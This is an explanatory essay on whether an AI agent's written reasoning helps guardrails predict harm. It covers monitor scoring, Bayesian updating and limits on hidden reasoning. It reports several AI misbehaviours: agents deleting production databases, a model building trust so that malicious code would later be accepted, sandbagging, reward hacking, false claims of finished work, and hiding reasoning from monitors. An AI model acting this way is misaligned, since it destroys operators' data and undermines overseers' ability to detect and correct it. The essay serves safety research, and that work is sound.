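# An AI agent's chain of thought as evidence for a guardrail that predicts harm

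## What is a guardrail that predicts harm, and what does it see of an agent's reasoning?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or using tools, to complete a task. A guardrail estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a guardrail can read this text as well as the action. The text may be the best available evidence of what the agent is trying to do, but it may also be wrong, and a capable agent with bad aims might write it to mislead.

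In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to free up space on a server, and the agent proposes a script that deletes a directory of customer records. Just before the script, the agent writes in its reasoning that the directory has a backup. If the backup exists, the deletion is at worst a nuisance because someone can restore the files, but otherwise the records are permanently lost. A guardrail that sees only the script cannot distinguish these situations, because the script is identical in both. The sentence about the backup would distinguish them if it were reliable, but it comes from the agent whose action the guardrail is assessing.

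Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that builds software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The backups were stored on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, so one deletion removed both. If the agent had written beforehand that a backup existed, the statement would have been true, but the call would still have destroyed the data.

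### From proposed action to decision

The guardrail receives the proposed action and its context: the task, the record of what the agent has done so far, and perhaps the agent's reasoning. The operators have specified in advance which harm they care about, in this case the permanent loss of data the company needs. The guardrail estimates the probability that this loss will follow if the script runs. This probability is the harm estimate. If it exceeds a threshold the operators chose, the guardrail blocks the script, and the agent has to find another way or ask a human. Otherwise the script runs.

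Suppose the threshold is 5%. A guardrail that ignores the remark about the backup might put the harm at 30% and block. A guardrail that believes the remark might put it at 1% and let exactly the same script through. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for checking every action because even thorough tests before release are only spot checks. An agent that passes them may still meet situations the testers never thought of, and it may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Estimating the probability of harm for each action avoids the need for representative tests, but it depends on the estimator, and Bengio lists among the open problems that an agent might learn to find loopholes in it.

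### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed design for such a guardrail. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would form explanations of the world and answer questions with probabilities. One of its uses would be to check the actions of agents that nobody fully trusts. To check an action, the predictor works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. The rule's wording may leave open, for example, whether the company has suffered the harm if it can restore its directory but needs two days to do it, and the guardrail's estimate should reflect that uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026)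 presents a later version of the design, which compares the predicted harm of the action with that of abstaining and applies the threshold to the difference.

The predictor is supposed to be "non-agentic". Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be to output probabilities. Its training objective would have a single correct answer to each question, given the data and the prior assumptions, so the system could not choose between answers based on their effects. It would also carry no memory from one query to the next.

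The predictor should be able to model a liar's plans without having plans of its own. By design, it treats a sentence like "a backup exists" as something the agent wrote, which may or may not be true. Its lack of goals is attractive in a guardrail because a checker with goals could skew its estimates to achieve them.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the organisation developing the system, gives an example of two probabilities that are easy to confuse. A user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer leads to harm, and the system withholds the answer. With the deletion script, the probability that a backup exists is likewise separate from the probability that the company loses its data, and the PocketOS case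 shows how both can be high at once.

The full predictor is a long-term plan. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues intend to fine-tune existing language models for the job, though they concede that these models are not perfectly reliable. The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool to attach to other companies' models. The first guardrails of this kind will therefore inherit some of the human-imitating habits that the long-term design is meant to remove. The 2025 proposal also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but leaves open how well the guardrail would protect against an agent that hides its goals.

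### What the agent writes before it acts

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Researchers first obtained such text by prompting ordinary language models to write out their reasoning, which improved their answers. Developers now train reasoning models to reason at length in writing, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

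Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this makes the trace worth reading. In the plain version of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the trace looks. The trace can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

There is also an architectural reason. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Within the stack, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so to carry out a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and take it in again as input. On a hard enough problem, the model therefore needs the trace as working memory. Korbak and colleagues call this a necessity to think out loud, in contrast to a propensity, where the model could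 solve the problem without writing out its reasoning but tends to write it out anyway.

The deletion script is an example of propensity. Deleting a directory takes very little reasoning, so the agent could have issued the command without writing anything about backups. It wrote about them out of habit, and a guardrail cannot rely on that habit to last if the agent has a reason to drop it.

Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part could be missing from the text. A model could also, in principle, use words with private meanings that no reader can decode. Korbak and colleagues think such private meanings are unlikely in current models, which learn from human writing and tend to use language as humans do.

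The guardrail's predictions also depend on which text it gets. Users of commercial reasoning models often see only a summary of the trace, written by another model, and a summary of a long trace may well drop the half-sentence about the backup. The agent's final report to the user is even further removed from the original reasoning, and training pushes such outputs towards looking helpful and harmless. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent gave a frank-sounding account, reported by TechSpot, in which it said it had guessed instead of verifying. Fortune (2025) described a similar admission from an agent of the coding platform Replit, which had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. These accounts may be accurate, but the agents wrote them after the damage, so they are not a record of the reasoning that led to it.

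### Flags and probabilities

A monitor is a model that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both and flags misbehaviour. Operators can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look into it more closely. Most of the evidence on the value of reading an agent's reasoning comes from monitors, so it helps to be exact about how researchers score them. Imagine 100 proposed actions, of which ten are harmful:

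| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the action | 8 | 9 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor does not flag, which here is two out of ten, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which here is nine out of 90, or 10%.

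A developer can usually lower a guardrail's miss rate by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

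Such a classifier is imperfect, but it may still work better than asking people to approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison doesn't count safe commands wrongly blocked, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

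Anthropic's classifier is placed where a guardrail would be, but it outputs a yes or no. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues have in mind must give a probability, which should be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the actions it rates at 10% lead to harm. A flag alone doesn't give that probability, because the chance that a flagged action is harmful depends on how common harmful actions are. In the table, the monitor flags 17 actions and eight of them are harmful, so a flag means a 47% chance of harm. In a workplace where one action in a thousand is harmful, the same monitor with the same two error rates would correctly flag eight of 10,000 actions and wrongly flag 999, so a flag would mean a chance of harm below 1%. A good monitor is therefore a useful input to a guardrail, but someone still has to convert its flags into probabilities for the setting where it is used.

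Anthropic's classifier also does not see the agent's reasoning, by design. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the deletion case, it would see the request to free up space and the command to delete, but not the sentence about the backup. The engineers worried that the agent could "talk the classifier into making a bad call". Performance on their test set of overeager actions also dropped when they put the agent's messages and the tool outputs back in. Since they added both at once, the result does not isolate the effect of the agent's own words. Anthropic describes its classifier and the monitoring of reasoning as complementary, because an agent's reasoning may reveal an intention that its actions do not yet show.

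### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors include Bengio and come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The paper argues that reading the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but is worth adding to the other methods. It also warns that developers could lose this method through carelessness.

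They point out that traces are useful because models that exploit a flaw in their training or obey instructions planted in a web page often say so there, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". A trace can also reveal a bad goal before the agent acts on it.

The fragility comes mostly from how developers build models. Much heavier reinforcement learning could make the traces drift away from readable English. A developer might grade the trace directly, say for brevity or inoffensiveness, which would teach the model to write traces that score well. Grading the final answers could indirectly have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the answers and the trace. New architectures might reason in internal numerical states, without needing words.

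Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They think a developer could reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They make no recommendation on whether to show traces to the public, because embarrassing traces would give companies a motive to train models to produce traces that look safe.

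Their warning most relevant to a guardrail is that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the task does not require written reasoning, because the model can do the harmful part of its thinking internally. A few months later, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examined what it would take to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, on reading the chain of thought. It concluded that significant technical and methodological advances were needed first, including ways to establish what dangerous things a model can do without writing down any reasoning.

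## What could the reasoning tell a guardrail that the actions do not?

The deletion script in the server example would look the same whether the agent believed a backup existed, had never thought about backups or wanted the records gone. A trace could separate these cases, because an agent may write down its goals, its plans and its beliefs about its situation.

### Intentions, plans and beliefs

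Knowing an agent's intention helps most when sabotage looks like poor work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. But if a model scores badly on a safety test, it may have lacked the ability, or it may have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers do not show which of these happened, but its reasoning might.

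Knowing the agent's plan helps when the first step is harmless. The system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed Astra building trust with the developers of an open-source project in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra made legitimate contributions so that the developers would later accept malicious code. A guardrail that checked only the first contribution would find ordinary, useful code. If the agent had written down why it was contributing, the guardrail could have raised its estimate of the risk of harm before any malicious code existed.

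An agent that means well can still cause harm if it mistakes a real system for a test, and its reasoning can reveal that mistake. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then took actions outside their permitted scope. If a guardrail has information that a server is real, but the agent's reasoning describes it as a test, the guardrail should estimate a higher risk because the agent will probably be less careful.

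Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give a theoretical reason why watching actions cannot settle these questions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, they assume that an agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the setting where people have observed it. Even then, two different internal models can fit all the observed behaviour but lead to different actions in a new setting.

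Their example is a medical AI that knows how each of two treatments affects ordinary patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit the AI's record equally well, but with one it would prefer the first treatment for these patients, and with the other it would prefer the second. Bellot and colleagues also show that observers cannot work out from behaviour alone how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be. Behaviour still narrows the possibilities, and a trace could narrow them further if what the agent writes depends on which internal model it has.

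### Harm without bad intent

However, the guardrail has to predict harm, and much harm comes from honest mistakes. In OpenAI's experience, coding agents generally misbehave because they are overeager and read instructions too permissively. They get around a restriction to finish a task, or carelessly do something destructive.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulated environment. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 actions as serious, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI made these judgements by reading the traces, so it could have missed a plan that Astra never wrote down. Still, if the labels are roughly right, a guardrail that looked only for malice would have missed all 34.

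Models may also misunderstand what they are allowed to do. UK AISI asked models about their own behaviour and found that even when they acknowledged an act that counted as cheating, they often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood. This evidence comes from the models' answers, not their reasoning traces, but an agent with the same misunderstanding could reason towards a harmful act without writing anything that sounds guilty.

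A trace can still help with honest mistakes if the mistaken belief appears in it. For example, a guardrail could check the claim "The directory has a backup." But as the PocketOS case showed, the claim can be true and the data still be lost. Conversely, an agent may intend to destroy records but lack the permissions to do it. Bad intent makes harm more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Some harmful actions would therefore have nothing suspicious written before them, even if the traces were completely honest and the guardrail read them perfectly.

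### How far a trace should move the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

*odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before reading × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless.

Suppose the guardrail looks at an action and puts the probability of harm at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. It then reads the trace and classes it as suspicious or clean. Suspicious traces appear in 60% of harmful cases and 3% of harmless ones. (These numbers are again only illustrative.) A harmless case can look suspicious if, for example, the agent tries a forbidden shortcut and then undoes it. OpenAI found traces like this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

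A suspicious trace has a likelihood ratio of 60/3, or 20. The odds rise to 20 to 49, which is a probability of about 29%. A clean trace appears in 40% of harmful cases and 97% of harmless ones, so its ratio is 40/97, or about 0.41. The odds fall to about 0.41 to 49, which is a probability of about 0.83%. The same result appears if we count 10,000 such actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
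|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious trace | 120 | 294 | 29% |
| Clean trace | 80 | 9,506 | 0.83% |
| All actions | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

The suspicious trace multiplies the odds of harm by 20, while the clean one divides them by only about 2.4. Suspicious text is strong evidence because it rarely appears when the action is harmless. Two in five harmful actions come with clean text, so a clean trace is much weaker evidence of safety. Averaged over all traces, the updated estimates must also equal the original 2%. About 96% of traces are clean, so each of them can lower the estimate only slightly.

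Reducing false alarms would barely strengthen the evidence from a clean trace. If only 1.5% of harmless cases had suspicious traces, a suspicious trace would multiply the odds of harm by 40, but a clean one would still divide them by only about 2.5. A clean trace would be as strong as the suspicious one in the example only if the miss rate fell from 40% to about 5%.

### Why more evidence should help, and when it might not

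On average, an ideal Bayesian reader does no worse by reading the chain of thought, because it changes its decision only when its updated probabilities imply that the change lowers the expected loss. Otherwise it makes the decision it would have made without reading.

Suppose a needless block counts as 1 unit of loss and a harmful action that gets through counts as 19, the ratio that justifies a 5% threshold. Without the traces, the guardrail allows all 10,000 actions because only 2% are harmful, which is below the threshold. The 200 harmful actions produce a loss of 3,800 units. With the traces, the guardrail blocks the 414 suspicious actions, and the loss falls to 1,814 units: 294 from needless blocks and 1,520 from the 80 harmful actions that still get through. The guarantee applies only to the average loss, and the operators of the 294 harmless actions would have been better off if the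 guardrail had not read the traces.

The argument depends on the guardrail having accurate estimates of how often each kind of trace occurs. Suppose the guardrail gives a riskier action a 20% chance of harm before it reads a clean trace. With the true miss rate of 40%, the estimate should fall to about 9%, and the guardrail should still block the action. If it mistakenly used a miss rate of 5%, it would lower the estimate to about 1.3% and allow an action that it would have blocked without reading the trace.

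The reader must also avoid counting the same fact twice. The initial estimate already reflects the action, so the likelihood ratio must measure what the trace adds. An agent that is about to delete files will usually write about deleting files, whether or not the deletion is harmful, so those words alone should not change the estimate.

The frequencies also have to hold in the cases where the guardrail uses them, but they may change when a developer releases a new model or when an agent conceals its aims. A language model that serves as a guardrail doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, and a confident sentence about a backup may sway it more than the evidence warrants. Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

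### Why the trace should be informative at all

If harmful and harmless actions came with the same kinds of trace, the likelihood ratio would be one and reading the trace would not help predict harm. The main reason to expect a difference on hard tasks is Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, which holds that if an agent needs the trace as working memory to work out how to cause harm, part of that work should be visible there. The argument does not apply to easier tasks, where the agent writes a trace only out of habit.

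*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this argument to define a quantity that developers can calculate. It breaks a network's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Many of these can run at the same time, but some need the results of others first. Adding four numbers, for instance, takes two rounds: one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. The depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

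Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that does not pass through anything a person could interpret, like a written word. Formally, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a giant table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, but the depth of any circuit that meets these conditions is an upper bound.

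For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, each at the longest text the model can handle. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so doubling the length adds only 20 operations. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out a chain roughly a thousand times longer, but part of that chain passes through text each time the model produces a token.

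Other designs would weaken the argument. If a model fed its internal state back into itself instead of a written word, its opaque depth would grow with every hidden reasoning step. If it also stored these states between queries, neither the size of the network nor the length of the text would limit that depth.

These bounds are hard to translate into specific tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theoretical result suggesting, under widely believed conjectures, that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning without writing it down. But nobody can tell from the figure 11,662 whether a particular plan to steal a password would fit within the limit. The limit also applies only to steps that must follow one another, and a large network can do an enormous amount of computation in parallel.

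Experiments give more direct evidence. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues studied tasks that a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, summarising the work, report that models struggled to do these tasks while hiding the relevant behaviour from a monitor that read the reasoning. They also warn that transformers can in theory hide computation in ordinary-looking text, so developers who trained a model to do this would probably succeed eventually.

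Even when a model needs the text to reach its answer, the text may not derive that answer correctly. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial school maths problems, where a program could check every written step. The training examples contained only correct reasoning, on problems of up to 15 operations. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In more than half of those traces, the form and arithmetic were correct but a step used the wrong quantities, which a casual reader could easily miss.

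They also trained models on traces that belonged to unrelated problems. These models still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but at 15 operations they solved only about 20%, while a normally trained model solved 98.8%. This fits the necessity argument, since the models needed a useful trace only for the long problems. Yet models trained on slightly scrambled traces did about as well as the normal model, even though none of their traces passed the check. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial agent. But a guardrail should not treat every step in a trace as sound just because the trace helped the agent.

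### How much can a current model do without writing?

A guardrail can rely on the necessity argument only if dangerous reasoning is too long for the model to do internally. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a measurement in OpenAI's system card of how much reasoning Astra can do internally. Astra had to answer competition maths problems in a single pass through its layers, with no written reasoning. It had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning that it solved half of the problems that take a person that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes.

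The exact figure is uncertain. The institute had limited time for testing and warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. The human times behind such measurements can also be rough. For a similar earlier measurement, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked another AI model to estimate how long a typical contestant would need.

Even so, the increase is large. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that pace, going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about three years, though their estimate also covers tasks other than competition maths. OpenAI also found in its tests that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. These included tasks that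 require an immediate numerical answer, so the model cannot move its working into the output.

A change in architecture might explain the jump. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which the model runs through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticised the reporting. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by Pachocki that the computational depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both accounts could be true, because a model can loop through fewer layers and end up with a similar total depth.

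If the statement is accurate, extra depth probably isn't the main explanation. Astra may have learned better shortcuts, or it may do more of the work in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly across openly available models in recent years. They want developers to report depth because doing so would reveal a switch to designs that reason in hidden states. They present this reporting as a complement to testing what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and Astra is a good example of why both are needed.

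Astra still seems to write out its longer reasoning. OpenAI gave the model coding tasks and secret maths problems, chosen so that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve them. Astra had to hide each answer in its code without a monitor noticing. It could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier than looking for unspecified misbehaviour.

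Half an hour of competition maths differs from half an hour of planning an attack, and the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. But many harmful actions need much less thought than that, and deleting a directory needs almost none. OpenAI also reports that Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. It attributes most of the decline in monitorability to such traces and says that Astra seems to have less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words.

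For a guardrail, this mostly makes a clean trace less reassuring. If suspicious traces appeared in only 30% of harmful cases, instead of the 60% in the earlier example, a suspicious trace would still raise the estimate from 2% to about 17%, but a clean trace would lower it only to about 1.5%.

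## How much does reading the reasoning improve detection, and when does it make it worse?

The more an agent's reasoning helps a monitor tell harmful actions from harmless ones, the more it should change the harm estimate. Researchers measure this by showing a monitor the same agent runs with and without the reasoning. In most published tests, the monitor catches more misbehaviour when it can read the reasoning. In one recent British simulation, however, it missed more than twice as many violations with the reasoning as without it.

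### Reward hacking in coding tasks

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential early study of agents working on coding tasks. These agents typically earn their reward when their code passes a set of tests, but they can also pass by tampering with the tests or exploiting a gap in them, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), monitors in the study detected reward hacking more effectively when they could read the agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs.

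*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, shows how the reasoning can help. It describes an agent given a coding task that nobody could complete honestly. In one run, the agent considered overriding how the program measures time and wrote that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". Someone who saw only the code would have to work out what the override was for. In another run, the agent hacked the tests and told the user it had implemented the fix, but its reasoning showed no sign of this.

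Coding tasks suit this research because researchers can often check independently whether the agent cheated. But a hacked test in a training environment usually causes no harm, so a monitor's recall on reward hacks doesn't measure its recall on harm. Recall on reward hacks may also drop if the model is trained against the monitor, since Baker and colleagues found that such training can encourage a model to conceal its hacks.

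### How researchers establish what the agent did

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer for each run. Guan and colleagues (December 2025) built 13 evaluations that establish that answer in three ways.

Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can label from the results. In the impossible coding tasks, an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, and the monitor has to detect it. In another evaluation, the agent gets a snapshot of OpenAI's codebase with a realistic task and a malicious side task. The monitor is not shown the side-task instruction and has to look for credible signs of sabotage.

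Process evaluations use maths and physics problems that have only a few known methods of solution. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. When the model gets the answer right, it has almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should be able to find that method in the trace.

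Intervention evaluations test whether a monitor can tell why an agent did something, rather than what it did, which outcome-property evaluations test. Researchers run the same task with and without a change to the input, such as a hint that a professor favours answer D, or a patient's own diagnosis added to a list of symptoms. If the model's answers shift, the change must have influenced some of them, and the monitor should find evidence of that influence in the reasoning.

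The outcome-property evaluations are closest to a guardrail's job, but they differ in two important ways. Their monitor reads a finished run, whereas a guardrail has to decide before the agent acts. Their labels also record misbehaviour, which need not cause harm. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors often flagged runs in which the agent attempted the malicious side task and failed. These flags counted as false alarms, so the researchers filtered out some of the cases. A guardrail that predicts harm would need to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, because a failed attempt may do no damage but is still a good reason to expect trouble from the agent's next action.

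### What the score measures

Guan and colleagues summarise a monitor's performance in one number, which they call g-mean²:

*g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate)*

A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because its false alarm rate is 100%.

They chose this score because models misbehave at different rates. Accuracy depends on how common misbehaviour is. If only one run in 100 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Recall is calculated only on bad runs and the false alarm rate only on good ones, so the score does not change just because bad runs become rarer. It can therefore be used to compare an agent that cheats often with one that rarely does.

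That advantage is also why a guardrail cannot read a probability of harm from the score, which deliberately leaves out how common harmful actions are. The score also hides which kind of error the monitor makes. Here are two hypothetical monitors with the same score, in a setting where 2% of actions are harmful:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 82% |
| False alarm rate | 18% | 1% |
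| g-mean² | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Probability of harm if it flags the action | 10% | 63% |
| Probability of harm if it does not | 0.02% | 0.37% |

A flag from monitor B is much stronger evidence of harm than a flag from monitor A, but the absence of a flag from monitor A is stronger evidence that there is no harm. A developer who knew only that both monitors scored 0.81 could not choose between them or convert their flags into harm estimates.

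### What the reasoning added

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as their main monitor and gave it either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything from each run. Its average performance was middling with only the actions and final answer. It did significantly better with only the reasoning, even though that excluded the commands the agent had run. It generally did best with everything.

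Recall was high in most of the outcome-property evaluations. In all but one, the few misses that the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels, often because it was unclear what counted as misbehaviour. The monitor did miss real cases in the remaining evaluation, where the agent could not finish its tasks because it lacked a tool or a vital piece of information. The agent misbehaved by claiming to have finished, or by not admitting that it couldn't. Saying that a job is done takes no planning, so the agent probably had no need to write anything revealing first.

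The reasoning also revealed little about whether the model was flattering the user. In one intervention evaluation, the model judged whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly, and the researchers varied whether the user was the writer or had given an opinion. OpenAI describes monitorability in this test as very low. A monitor with a high average score may therefore still miss the property that a particular guardrail needs to detect.

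Guan and colleagues ran the same models at several reasoning settings and found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. They also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the small loss of ability a monitorability tax, and the operator also pays for more computing. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

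A long trace can still omit the relevant fact. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even when the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

Guan and colleagues found that a monitor's performance improved faster with longer reasoning when it could see the agent's reasoning than when it could see only the actions. This is encouraging for a guardrail that is weaker than the agent it checks, because it could make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer.

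These results may overstate the monitors' ability. The monitors were all OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the writing habits of other OpenAI models. In the intervention tests, the monitor was also told which influence to look for, whereas a guardrail in use would often have to notice a problem that nobody had described to it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gave its monitor the same information, along with the full trace, and still found that monitoring could be unreliable.

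The agents were also older than today's. The strongest in the main comparison was GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, though this conclusion is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade them.

Finally, Guan and colleagues did not tune their monitors to a chosen false alarm rate on ordinary work. They expect false alarms to be rarer there than in their tests, but we would need a measured rate to turn a guardrail's flag into a probability of harm.

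### Causal recall

Fu and colleagues at Yale criticized the intervention score in October 2026. When a model gives the hinted answer, nobody can tell from that run alone whether the hint was the reason, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Researchers want to know how many of the answers caused by the hint the monitor detects, which Fu and colleagues call causal recall.

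Suppose a model answers a question 100 times without a hint and gives answer D in 30 runs. With a hint pointing to D, it gives D in 80 runs out of 100. The hint must therefore have caused at least 50 of the 80 answers, or 62.5%. Guan and colleagues divide the share of the 80 runs that the monitor flags by this minimum share and cap the result at one. A monitor that flags 50 of the 80 therefore gets a recall score of one, but the score does not show whether the hint caused those 50 answers.

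Now suppose a developer trains the model to write clearer reasoning, and its answers stay the same. For simplicity, assume that the hint never turned the model away from D, so that it caused exactly 50 of the answers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs among the 50 that the hint caused | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged runs among the 30 that would have given D anyway | 0 | 30 |
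| Total flagged | 40 | 50 |
| Recall as Guan and colleagues estimate it | 80% | 100% |
| Causal recall | 80% | 40% |

The estimated recall has risen to 100% while the monitor's ability to detect what the hint caused has halved. This could happen if training taught the model to mention hints mainly when it already agreed with them. In a real experiment, researchers would see only the totals. They could not sort the 80 runs into the two groups, because each run happens either with the hint or without it.

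They can still put limits on causal recall. Let *D* be the share of the 80 runs that the monitor flags, and *R* the minimum share that the hint must have caused. Fu and colleagues prove that:

*(D + R − 1) / R ≤ causal recall ≤ D / R*

A negative lower limit counts as zero, and an upper limit above one counts as one. The upper limit is the recall estimate that Guan and colleagues use. The lower limit assumes that as many of the monitor's flags as possible fell on runs that would have given D anyway. In the example, *D* and *R* are both 0.625 after training, so causal recall could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

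Fu and colleagues also trained small models to describe the role of hints and other interventions in their reasoning, and scores based on either limit generally improved. But for one model, on logic questions with an answer cue, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22, so the result would have looked like clear progress if only the upper limit had been used.

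The worst case may be rare in practice. Guan and colleagues wrote some test cases in which the model mentioned the hint and gave the hinted answer, but not because of the hint. Their monitor seldom flagged these, so mentioning a hint usually wasn't enough to trigger a flag. They also recommended tasks where the model rarely gives the target answer without the hint, such as open-ended questions. If it never does, the two limits meet and causal recall equals the observed flagging rate. According to Fu and colleagues, Guan and colleagues have since derived equivalent limits themselves, in a research note of 20 October 2026.

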